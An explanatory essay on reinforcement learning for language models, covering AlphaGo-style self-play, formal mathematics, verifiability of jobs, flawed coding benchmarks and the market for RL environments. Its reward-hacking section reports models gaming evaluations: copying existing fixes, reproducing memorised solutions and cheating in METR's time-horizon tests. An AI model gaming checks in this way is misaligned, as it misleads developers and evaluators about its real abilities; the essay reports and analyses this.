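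If a base model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. It would need about 2.3 million attempts to have a 90% chance of solving it at least once. At 5,000 tokens each and R1's original price, these attempts would cost about $25,000, and someone would still have to recognise the correct one. If RL raised the reliability of each step to 95%, the model would solve the problem on 36% of attempts. Its users would see this as a new ability, even though the model had learned no new steps.

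A problem that the model solves once in a million attempts therefore shouldn't count as one it can already solve in any practical sense, or as one that RL can easily teach it to solve. R1-Zero's training run contained about 5.3 million rollouts. If DeepSeek had used all of them on one such problem, it could have expected about five successes.

Training on easier problems first can get RL started with less compute. If the model practised the same steps on shorter problems until it got each step right 80% of the time, it would solve the 20-step problem on about 1% of attempts. A group of 16 rollouts would then contain at least one success about 17% of the time, which is enough for ordinary RL to work on the 20-step problem itself. RL could therefore go well beyond what the base model can do in any practical number of attempts, without further pretraining.

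The method fails if a problem requires a step the base model almost never takes, such as using a theorem it has never seen. Practice on shorter problems doesn't help then, because none of the attempts contains the missing step. The developer would have to supply it through better pretraining, a teacher's example or a lookup tool. How far RL can take a base model therefore depends on how many hard problems consist entirely of steps the model can take at least sometimes, and none of these studies measured that number.

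## From AlphaGo's self-play to learning from experience

In the board game Go, reinforcement learning (RL) took a program from random moves to superhuman play in a few days, without any human games to learn from. People who expect RL to take language models past human experts often cite this as a precedent. It shows that RL can improve a program far beyond its starting point, but the Go program had several advantages that language models mostly lack.

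### AlphaGo started from human games

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo narrowed the search. DeepMind trained a policy network, which suggests moves, on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It learned to predict the expert's move 57% of the time.

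The network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made every move by the winner more likely and every move by the loser less likely, much as GRPO gives all tokens in a rollout the same credit. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one that had only imitated people, a lead of at least 240 Elo points.

DeepMind also trained a value network to predict the winner from any position. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a search through possible continuations. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

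AlphaGo's search worked better with the imitation network than with the RL-trained one, although the imitation network was the weaker player by itself. The researchers attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, while RL had concentrated on the single best one. The finding resembles the later dispute about pass@k.

### Learning from search

DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and trained it without the human games that AlphaGo had learned from. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started from a network with random parameters. For each position, the network output a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who would win.

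Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. In each simulation, it repeatedly chose the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average estimated result of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is how often the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with moves the network gives a high probability and shifts towards moves with high average results.

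Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search ends up trying them 200, 1,300 and 100 times. The search has found that the second move is better than it looked, and its visit counts give new probabilities of about 12%, 81% and 6%. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − sum over moves of π · log p

where π stands for the search's probabilities and z is the final result, +1 or −1. The network learns to suggest straight away the move that the search took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better suggestions and finds better moves still.

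In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the player because both are the same network. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

DeepMind trained a larger version for 40 days and measured its strength with and without search:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |
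| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which also used human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds per move | 5,185 |

Search raised the program's Elo rating by 2,130 points. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the program without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full version. Brown cites this gap in his lectures as a precedent for giving language models more time to think. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he says that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move instantly.

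AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. DeepMind needed a lot of hardware to train it that quickly, including 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

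### Imitation and its limits

Proponents conclude from these programs that a system that imitates people will end up about as good as people, while one that learns from outcomes can keep improving. DeepMind tested this in Go by training a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict expert moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but within 24 hours of training, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to prefer variations that professionals had not known.

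However, AlphaGo Master became superhuman even though it used human games and hand-designed features as well as RL. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero. Its success suggests that learning from outcomes matters more than starting without human data, which is encouraging for language models because they also start from human data.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton apply the lesson to AI in general. They argue that AI has passed through an "era of simulation", in which RL mastered games, and an "era of human data", in which language models became broadly competent by imitating people. They believe developers will soon have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and new theorems and technologies are not in that data anyway. They conclude that future systems will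 have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

They expect such systems to differ from today's chatbots in four ways:

- **Streams.** An agent would keep learning over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- **Actions and observations.** It would operate software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as exchanging text with people.
- **Grounded rewards.** Its rewards would come from measured consequences. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, for example, instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice.
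- **Planning and reasoning.** It would predict what its actions will do to the world and might develop ways of thinking that don't resemble human language.

Silver and Sutton argue that training a system on expert approval limits its performance, because it can't discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. They write that an AI trained to match expert answers 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and would have needed experiments to get further.

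"Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes DeepSeek's R1 as an early sign of the new era, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only partly fits the paper's description of that era. The model works on separate problems rather than learning from a continuous stream of experience, and people wrote many of the answer keys. Training with an answer key can teach a model a new way to reach a known answer, but if the key is wrong, the correct answer earns no reward.

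### Comparing Go with language

Self-play worked so well in board games because these games meet five conditions. For language models, mathematics and programming meet some of them, and other domains meet few.

| Condition | Go and chess | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | The program knows exactly which position each move leads to | Proof checkers and code interpreters are just as exact, but a customer's reaction is not |
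| Free simulation | AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours | Practice is cheap in mathematics and short programs, but slow when it involves people or physical experiments |
| A certain result | The rules determine who won | A proof checker is about as reliable, tests can miss errors, and most writing has no comparable check |
| An automatic curriculum | The opponent is always as strong as the player | Someone has to supply problems of suitable difficulty and replace them as the model improves |
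| Few legal moves | About 250 per position in Go | Often 100,000 or more possible tokens at every step |

Self-play creates an automatic curriculum. Even two players who move at random will finish a game of Go, and one of them will win, so the system can learn from the first game. Because its opponent improves with it, the player keeps winning about half its games, which is also the most useful success rate for GRPO.

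A language model with random parameters has no such starting point. If it chose among 100,000 tokens at random, it would write a particular three-token answer once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Shen and colleagues say that learning from experience alone isn't yet practical for language models because the choice of tokens is so large and rewards are so rare, so the models need pretraining first.

The number of possible tokens also makes search harder. DeepSeek tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts in the R1 preprint. The tree of possible texts grew too fast, and when the researchers limited its growth, the model got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning. AlphaGo's search is unsuited to some games as well. Brown, who built poker programs before joining OpenAI, told Sequoia Capital that it doesn't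 work in poker.

The usual training for reasoning models is closer to the second stage of the original AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero. It starts from imitation and reinforces whole attempts according to their final results, without using search to produce a better target for each step.

### AlphaProof and formal mathematics

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Lean gives RL exact rules, practice that is easy to run, and results that are certain. Google DeepMind used it to build AlphaProof. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero.

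Lean doesn't supply the problems, however. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million ordinary problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean. This grew into a training set of about 80 million formal problems. A bad translation may still be useful, since it gives the system a different statement to try to prove or disprove.

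AlphaProof began with human examples, as AlphaGo did. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through RL.

For especially hard problems, DeepMind also had the system train with RL while working on an answer. The system generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains only on those. Solving an easier variant can teach it a step that the original requires. This method takes a great deal of computation for each answer.

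Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and its companion geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result equivalent to a silver medal. But Boulay, Moulin and Chai point out in *Alphaproof and the IMO* that people had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. The result also took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), while the students had nine hours. The two problems the systems didn't solve were both in combinatorics.

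Later systems have gone further. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, in Lean, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. AxiomProver and another system, Aristotle, have also written formal solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But research-level work can still need a lot of human help. Two experts worked with Numina-Lean-Agent to formalise a known theorem, and in another project a mathematician guided the AI for ten days.

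It is hard to say how much of this progress came from self-play, since Aristotle combines a tree search with informal reasoning and Seed-Prover learned to use tools during training. General reasoning models reached gold-medal standard in 2025 by writing proofs in ordinary language, so formal training was not necessary for contest mathematics. The main advantage of formal training is a reliable reward for proofs that no human has checked, which matters more on problems beyond the contests.

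### Models that set their own problems

A model that writes its own problems could make them harder as it improves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model both propose and solve small programming tasks. Each task involved a program, an input and an output, and the model had to work out one of them from the other two. A Python interpreter checked whether each task was valid and each solution correct.

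The proposer's reward was

1 − (the solver's average success rate)

or zero if the solver never succeeded. A task that the solver always gets right earns nothing, and a task it gets right one time in ten earns 0.9. The proposer therefore has a reason to write problems that are hard but still solvable.

This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score on mathematics and programming tests by about 10 points without any human-written training problems. A Llama model gained only about 3 points. Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards, so the larger gain may partly reflect abilities the model already had.

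*R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to mathematics questions, for which there was no interpreter to supply the answers. Two copies of a model took the roles of challenger and solver. If p is the share of the solver's attempts that agree on the most common answer, the challenger's main reward was

1 − 2 · |p − ½|

This is highest when half the attempts agree. The solver then trained on the majority answer as if it were correct. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests over three rounds. But the method, which made its questions harder automatically, had no way to verify the answers. As the questions got harder, the accuracy of the majority answers fell from about 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

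Real games avoid this problem because the rules decide who wins. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained language models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the poker game alone reportedly improved its results by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, more than training it to imitate 25,000 expert games did.

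This is surprising evidence of transfer, since the game contains no school mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggest that the game rewarded habits such as considering cases and estimating expected values. But a player soon runs out of things to learn from a three-card game, whereas Go can provide years of increasingly difficult practice. Larger language games with clear winners may reward skills that have little to do with useful work.

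### How much one result can teach

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doubts that RL in its usual form is a good way to learn. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared it to "sucking supervision through a straw". He was describing the credit-assignment problem, in which one final reward reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns. He thinks a person would instead review the work and decide which parts had helped.

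His point can be stated in bits. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit, and only if the two outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, each result carries about 0.08 bits on average. Over the 5.3 million rollouts in R1-Zero's training, the reward for correct answers therefore provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. By comparison, the model had been pretrained on trillions of tokens.

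A small amount of reward can evidently support a lot of learning. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, and its only reward was the result of each game, yet it became superhuman at Go.

This answers only part of Karpathy's objection, because AlphaGo Zero didn't learn from results alone. Its search used the known rules and the network's predictions to produce a detailed target for every position, so it also learned which moves to prefer in the middle of a game. The original AlphaGo's second training stage is closer to GRPO, because it applied each game's result to all the moves the network had made in that game. It still produced a network that won more than 80% of its games against its predecessor, which shows that crude credit assignment can work.

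A pretrained model may also need fewer bits than a beginner. In principle, twenty yes-or-no results are enough to pick out one of a million strategies. If the model already contains a good strategy and RL only has to find it, rewards that carry little information could be enough. They would limit RL much more if the model had to learn something absent from the base model.

Developers can also get more training signal from each attempt by using critics, rewards for individual steps or feedback that explains an error, though all of these can be wrong. Karpathy thinks RL is better than the imitation that came before it. His objection is therefore mainly a reason to expect that RL will be inefficient and that better methods will replace it.

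### Where superhuman results are plausible

Formal mathematics is the most promising area for repeating AlphaGo's result with language models. A proof checker can verify a proof that no mathematician would have thought of, and a model can practise continuously. But the model still needs a supply of worthwhile problems, and a proof checker can't identify which theorems are interesting. Superhuman skill at proving given statements is therefore easier to foresee than superhuman mathematical research as a whole.

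Some programming tasks suit this kind of learning nearly as well as Go does. A computer can measure how fast a program runs, and improvement need not stop at the speed of the best human-written version. Correctness is harder to establish, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. The comparison with Go is much weaker for software whose purpose is vague or whose users keep changing their minds.

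Silver and Sutton hope to extend learning from outcomes to medicine, education and science by using existing measurements, from exam results to carbon dioxide levels. They suggest that a neural network could combine these measurements into a reward that suits each user's goal, and that the user's feedback could correct that reward over time. They acknowledge that earlier RL systems did not progress from games with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They describe how developers might achieve this, but report no experiment in which a system has done so.

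Real-world practice is also slow. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games per second. A laboratory running 5,000 week-long experiments at a time would need almost 19 years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. A language model might need far fewer experiments because it has already been trained on a lot of science, but nobody has measured how many fewer. Silver and Sutton themselves expect the time that physical experiments take to slow AI's self-improvement, and give drug trials as an example.

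## Which valuable tasks can be checked cheaply

Most paid work, unlike a game of Go, doesn't end with a result that a program can determine automatically, so how far RLVR can improve AI at useful work depends partly on how many jobs produce results that someone can check quickly, cheaply and reliably.

### The gap between solving and checking

A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap "asymmetry of verification" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. However, a quick look wouldn't reveal a security hole.

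Some tasks take as much work to check as to do, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. It is easy to recommend a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Preparation can greatly reduce the work of checking each attempt. A program can mark a contest problem instantly if it has an answer key, and it can mark a piece of code if it has a good set of tests. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, but the developer can reuse them for every attempt. If an expert spends two hours on a key and the model then makes 5,000 attempts, the expert's time comes to less than two seconds per attempt.

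A user with a new contest problem has no answer key and can't check the model's answer this way. Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes this from a coding task that comes with its own tests, where the user can check new answers too. RLVR requires a way to check only the training problems. A firm could train a model on last year's tax returns, using its accountants' finished returns as the key, and then have it prepare this year's, which have no key yet.

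### Wei's law and its conditions

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. By "easy to verify" he means that a task meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
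4. The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The verifier can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, makes a similar claim but adds that the model must be able to start again from the same point. This rules out a lot of work with people, such as negotiation, where the other side remembers the previous attempt.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without meeting them, so the benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Results since he wrote are a fairer test, and so far they support him, most clearly the rise in scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems.

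The law is also hard to refute. A proof checker could verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, but RL can't reinforce a proof the model never finds. If the hypothesis stays unproven, a defender of the law can say the problem wasn't yet possible to solve.

Some of the five conditions matter more than others. Being able to rank solutions isn't essential, since R1-Zero learned from right-or-wrong rewards. But ranking helps when complete successes are rare or when nobody knows the best possible result. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes and scores solutions to problems such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. A better solution to one such problem is valuable even if nothing carries over to other problems.

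A check doesn't have to take seconds, since a ten-minute test adds little time to a task that takes an agent three hours. Long delays are a much bigger problem. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, so it would have lasted about 28 years if each step had to wait a day for its rewards. Running more checks in parallel would not help much, because each step starts from the model that the previous one produced.

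Wei argues that the law holds because verifiable tasks give the model a lot of signal at every training step. That is doubtful for long tasks, where a single pass or fail verdict covers a lot of text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in its May 2025 update.

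The most important condition may be that the verdict matches real quality, because this can fail without anyone noticing. A faulty verifier can produce a rising reward curve that looks like success, whereas a slow one obviously delays training.

### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ greatly in how long they take and how they go wrong. The times below are rough.

| Verifier | What it does | Time per check | Typical errors |
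|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Compares the final answer with a stored one | Under a second | Accepts lucky guesses, and the key may be wrong |
| Proof checker | Checks each step of a formal proof | Usually seconds | Almost none, but the formal statement may not match the intended one |
| Unit tests | Run a program on chosen inputs | Seconds to minutes | Miss bugs, or reject valid solutions |
| End state of software | Inspects what an agent left behind, such as a booking | Seconds | Misses unwanted side effects |
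| Simulator | Predicts how a design would behave | Seconds to days | Reality differs from the simulation |
| Expert rubric | Scores work against a list of criteria | Seconds for a judging model, up to hours for an expert | Graders disagree, or reward polish over substance |
| Real-world outcome | Waits to see what happens | Days to years | Luck and outside events affect the result |

Quick verifiers usually take more preparation, because someone must write an answer key, tests or a simulator. A real outcome takes no preparation and measures what people care about, but it arrives late and often only once. Developers can combine several kinds of verification, for instance by simulating thousands of designs and building only the best ten.

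### What can be checked in different jobs

Fixing software bugs is one of the easiest jobs to check, partly because programmers have public archives of problems, solutions and tests, which few other professions have. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an automated method that starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). It selects those that fixed a described problem and came with tests, then runs the tests before and after the fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, and every test that failed must pass afterwards without anything else breaking. This leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original pull requests.

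Tests don't cover everything that makes a fix good. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI article. They quote a researcher who says that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better design decisions than others. Keles notes that programmers usually do more than run automatic checks, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

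In chip design, simulators can check whether a circuit computes the right outputs and estimate its speed, size and power use, but they can't fully predict how the manufactured chip will behave. Making a chip takes months and a lot of money, so a model could get millions of simulated results for each result from a real chip.

A program can check many spreadsheet tasks, such as a table of revenue by region or a company's five-year growth rate, by comparing the finished file with a reference solution. This works less well for a financial forecast, where the formulas may be correct but the assumptions unreasonable.

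Much of a tax return is easy to check. Software can check the arithmetic, and an accountant can prepare the correct return for an invented client in advance, to compare with the model's. GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, includes such a return. But nobody can tell from the form alone whether a real client forgot to mention some income. Some claims also depend on unsettled law. The tax authority may challenge them years later or never look at them, so the lack of a challenge doesn't prove that they were right.

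Legal drafting is even harder to check. A program can check whether the cited cases exist, whether the required clauses are there and whether the document uses its defined terms consistently. Lawyers can write rubrics for much of the rest. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody of Mercor, which sells training data and tasks to AI developers, presents a legal environment built with lawyers from top firms and reports large gains from modest compute. But a contract is only really tested in a dispute, which may happen ten years later or not at all.

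In drug discovery, a program can estimate in minutes how well a molecule will bind to its target, and a laboratory can measure the binding in days or weeks. Clinical trials take years to show whether the drug helps patients, and most drugs that enter them fail. A model rewarded for the program's estimate would get better at designing molecules that are predicted to bind well, which is useful but only a small part of finding a drug that works.

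Management has almost no verifiers that are easy to run. A program can check that a budget adds up or that a plan covers every department, but not whether a reorganisation was wise. The results take years to appear and also depend on competitors and the economy, and nobody can rerun those years without the reorganisation to compare.

Most jobs include some tasks that a program can check and some that it can't. A model might become excellent at a lawyer's citations and an accountant's arithmetic well before it can be trusted with either job.

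### When wrong answers pass

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard problems and gets 1% of them right. Its verifier accepts every right attempt, but also 2% of the wrong ones. It therefore rewards 100 right attempts and 198 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are wrong. In general,

share of rewarded attempts that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [ p + f(1 − p) ]

where p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass. For only 10% of the rewarded attempts to be wrong, the verifier could accept no more than about one wrong attempt in 900.

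The effect on the model depends on whether the errors are random. If every wrong attempt has the same 2% chance of passing, right attempts still get a much higher reward on average. In a large group, GRPO would give right attempts an advantage of about +5.7 and wrong ones an average of −0.06. Training would be noisier than with a perfect verifier but still make right answers more common.

If all 198 share a flaw that the verifier cannot detect, attempts with that flaw always pass and get the same +5.7 as the right ones, and they start out twice as common. If training makes both kinds more common in proportion until no other attempts remain, the model will be wrong about two thirds of the time while the verifier passes every attempt.

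If a verifier rejects every right answer to a problem, the problem looks impossible and the compute spent on it is wasted. If it accepts only one kind of right answer, the model learns to guess what the test writer had in mind.

### Errors in coding tests

These errors are common even in coding, where checking is supposed to be easy. OpenAI selected the 500 bug-fixing problems in SWE-bench Verified from a larger set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examined the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each.

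They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems, which is about 82 of the 500. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for instance, required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The other 5.1% had various other faults.

A model can still pass such tests if it has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

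OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An outside audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

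If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, which implies that it passed some of the broken tasks. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original fix or benefited from tests that were too lenient. The engineers named lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' figure was 4.1%.

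Lenient tests may be more common than these audits suggest. The first audit examined only problems that a model often failed, so it would have missed most problems whose tests were too easy to pass. Lenient tests are also the more dangerous kind for training because they reward bad work.

The problems in these benchmarks come from public pull requests, as do many training tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. Companies don't publish error rates for their training tasks. But three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and few companies could pay for that much review of tens of thousands of tasks.

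### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a model earns a reward without doing what the task was meant to require. It's a particular problem in RL because training searches for whatever the verifier will accept. A check that works on honest attempts may fail once a model has made millions of attempts and training has reinforced the ones that wrongly passed.

The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that, in a study by the AI coding company Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 found an existing fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks. When Cursor blocked access to existing fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had copied fixes for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding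 test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions.

Cheating can distort measurements much more than that. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

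| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures robust. It thinks the model is not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

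Frequent cheating in a test doesn't prove that training taught the model to cheat. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect the rate. Barber and Denain write that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but METR's result is a reason to doubt that this improvement will continue steadily.

### The market for RL environments

AI companies now buy tasks from specialist suppliers as well as making their own. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader that checks the result. The model works on the task in an RL environment, which is a simulated setting and the actions the model can take there. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, the instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. Copies of office software can support hundreds of tasks each, while coding environments often contain only one task.

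The supplier then has to make the tasks hard enough to be useful but not impossible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never succeeds, the task may be faulty, so suppliers may ask a second person to solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model's success rate reaches about 70%.

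Barber and Denain collected these prices from their interviews and from other reports:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |
| Compute used to train on one task | About $2,400 |

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that companies should spend more on each task, because saving money on poor tasks could waste more in compute than it saves. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments and would benefit. Suppose a company buys a copy of Slack for $300,000 and 300 tasks at $1,000 each. It pays $600,000, or $2,000 per task, and then spends about $720,000 on training compute.

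AI companies' total spending on environments is unclear. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. But *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and projected that this would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $1 billion would be far less than the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026.

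The suppliers have grown quickly. Mercor had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to a report relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. It pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts it hires. Mercor also sells other training data and evaluation, so not all of its revenue comes from environments. In July it announced that it was buying Deeptune, which designs environments. An executive at Scale AI said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier, according to Kantrowitz (2026) in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*.

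The first training tasks were in mathematics and coding, and coding tasks are still in great demand. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking, and another said that mathematics doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. Demand is growing for tasks based on office work, such as updating customer records, filing expense reports and making slides. Suppliers can also combine several programs in one task. In an example from Kourabi and Patel, an agent is halfway through writing code when it gets a Slack message asking for a change.

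For work without a single right answer, suppliers pay professionals to define what counts as good. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a supplier might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire management consultants and designers to write a grading rubric for slide decks.

Many environments are bad. A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that suppliers often use AI to build copies of websites that are too faulty to train on. Other interviewees said that hiring experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Some contractors may hand the job to a language model. Auriel W, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, complains in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that suppliers don't look at what models do in their environments, and that broken environments make models worse.

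ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies have bought the same RL environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those environments work. This suggests that buyers find it hard to judge quality in advance. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* questions some people's expectation that AI will improve sharply once companies get better environments.

### Whether most work can be made checkable

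People who sell environments tend to believe they can make almost any job checkable. In CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026), Foody predicts that each job will require separate AI agents, and that companies will all have to find ways of training and testing these agents on the work they do themselves. Wei is also optimistic, because preparation can make a slow-to-check task quick to check.

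Cost is unlikely to stop companies from writing training tasks for an occupation. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people at $60,000 a year. Writing 5,000 tasks for it at $2,000 each would cost $10 million, or less than 0.2% of one year's wages. The investment could pay off even if the resulting model took over only a small part of the work. Companies can also learn from their own products, for instance by recording which of an AI's suggested code changes programmers keep.

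Sceptics doubt that such tasks capture the important parts of a job. Karpathy expects AI to lag in creative and strategic work, and in tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense. Where no verifier exists, he writes, progress depends on imitation or on models generalising from other tasks. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that RL produces some generalisation but has "fundamental limitations". If he is right, suppliers would have to build separate tasks for nearly every kind of work.

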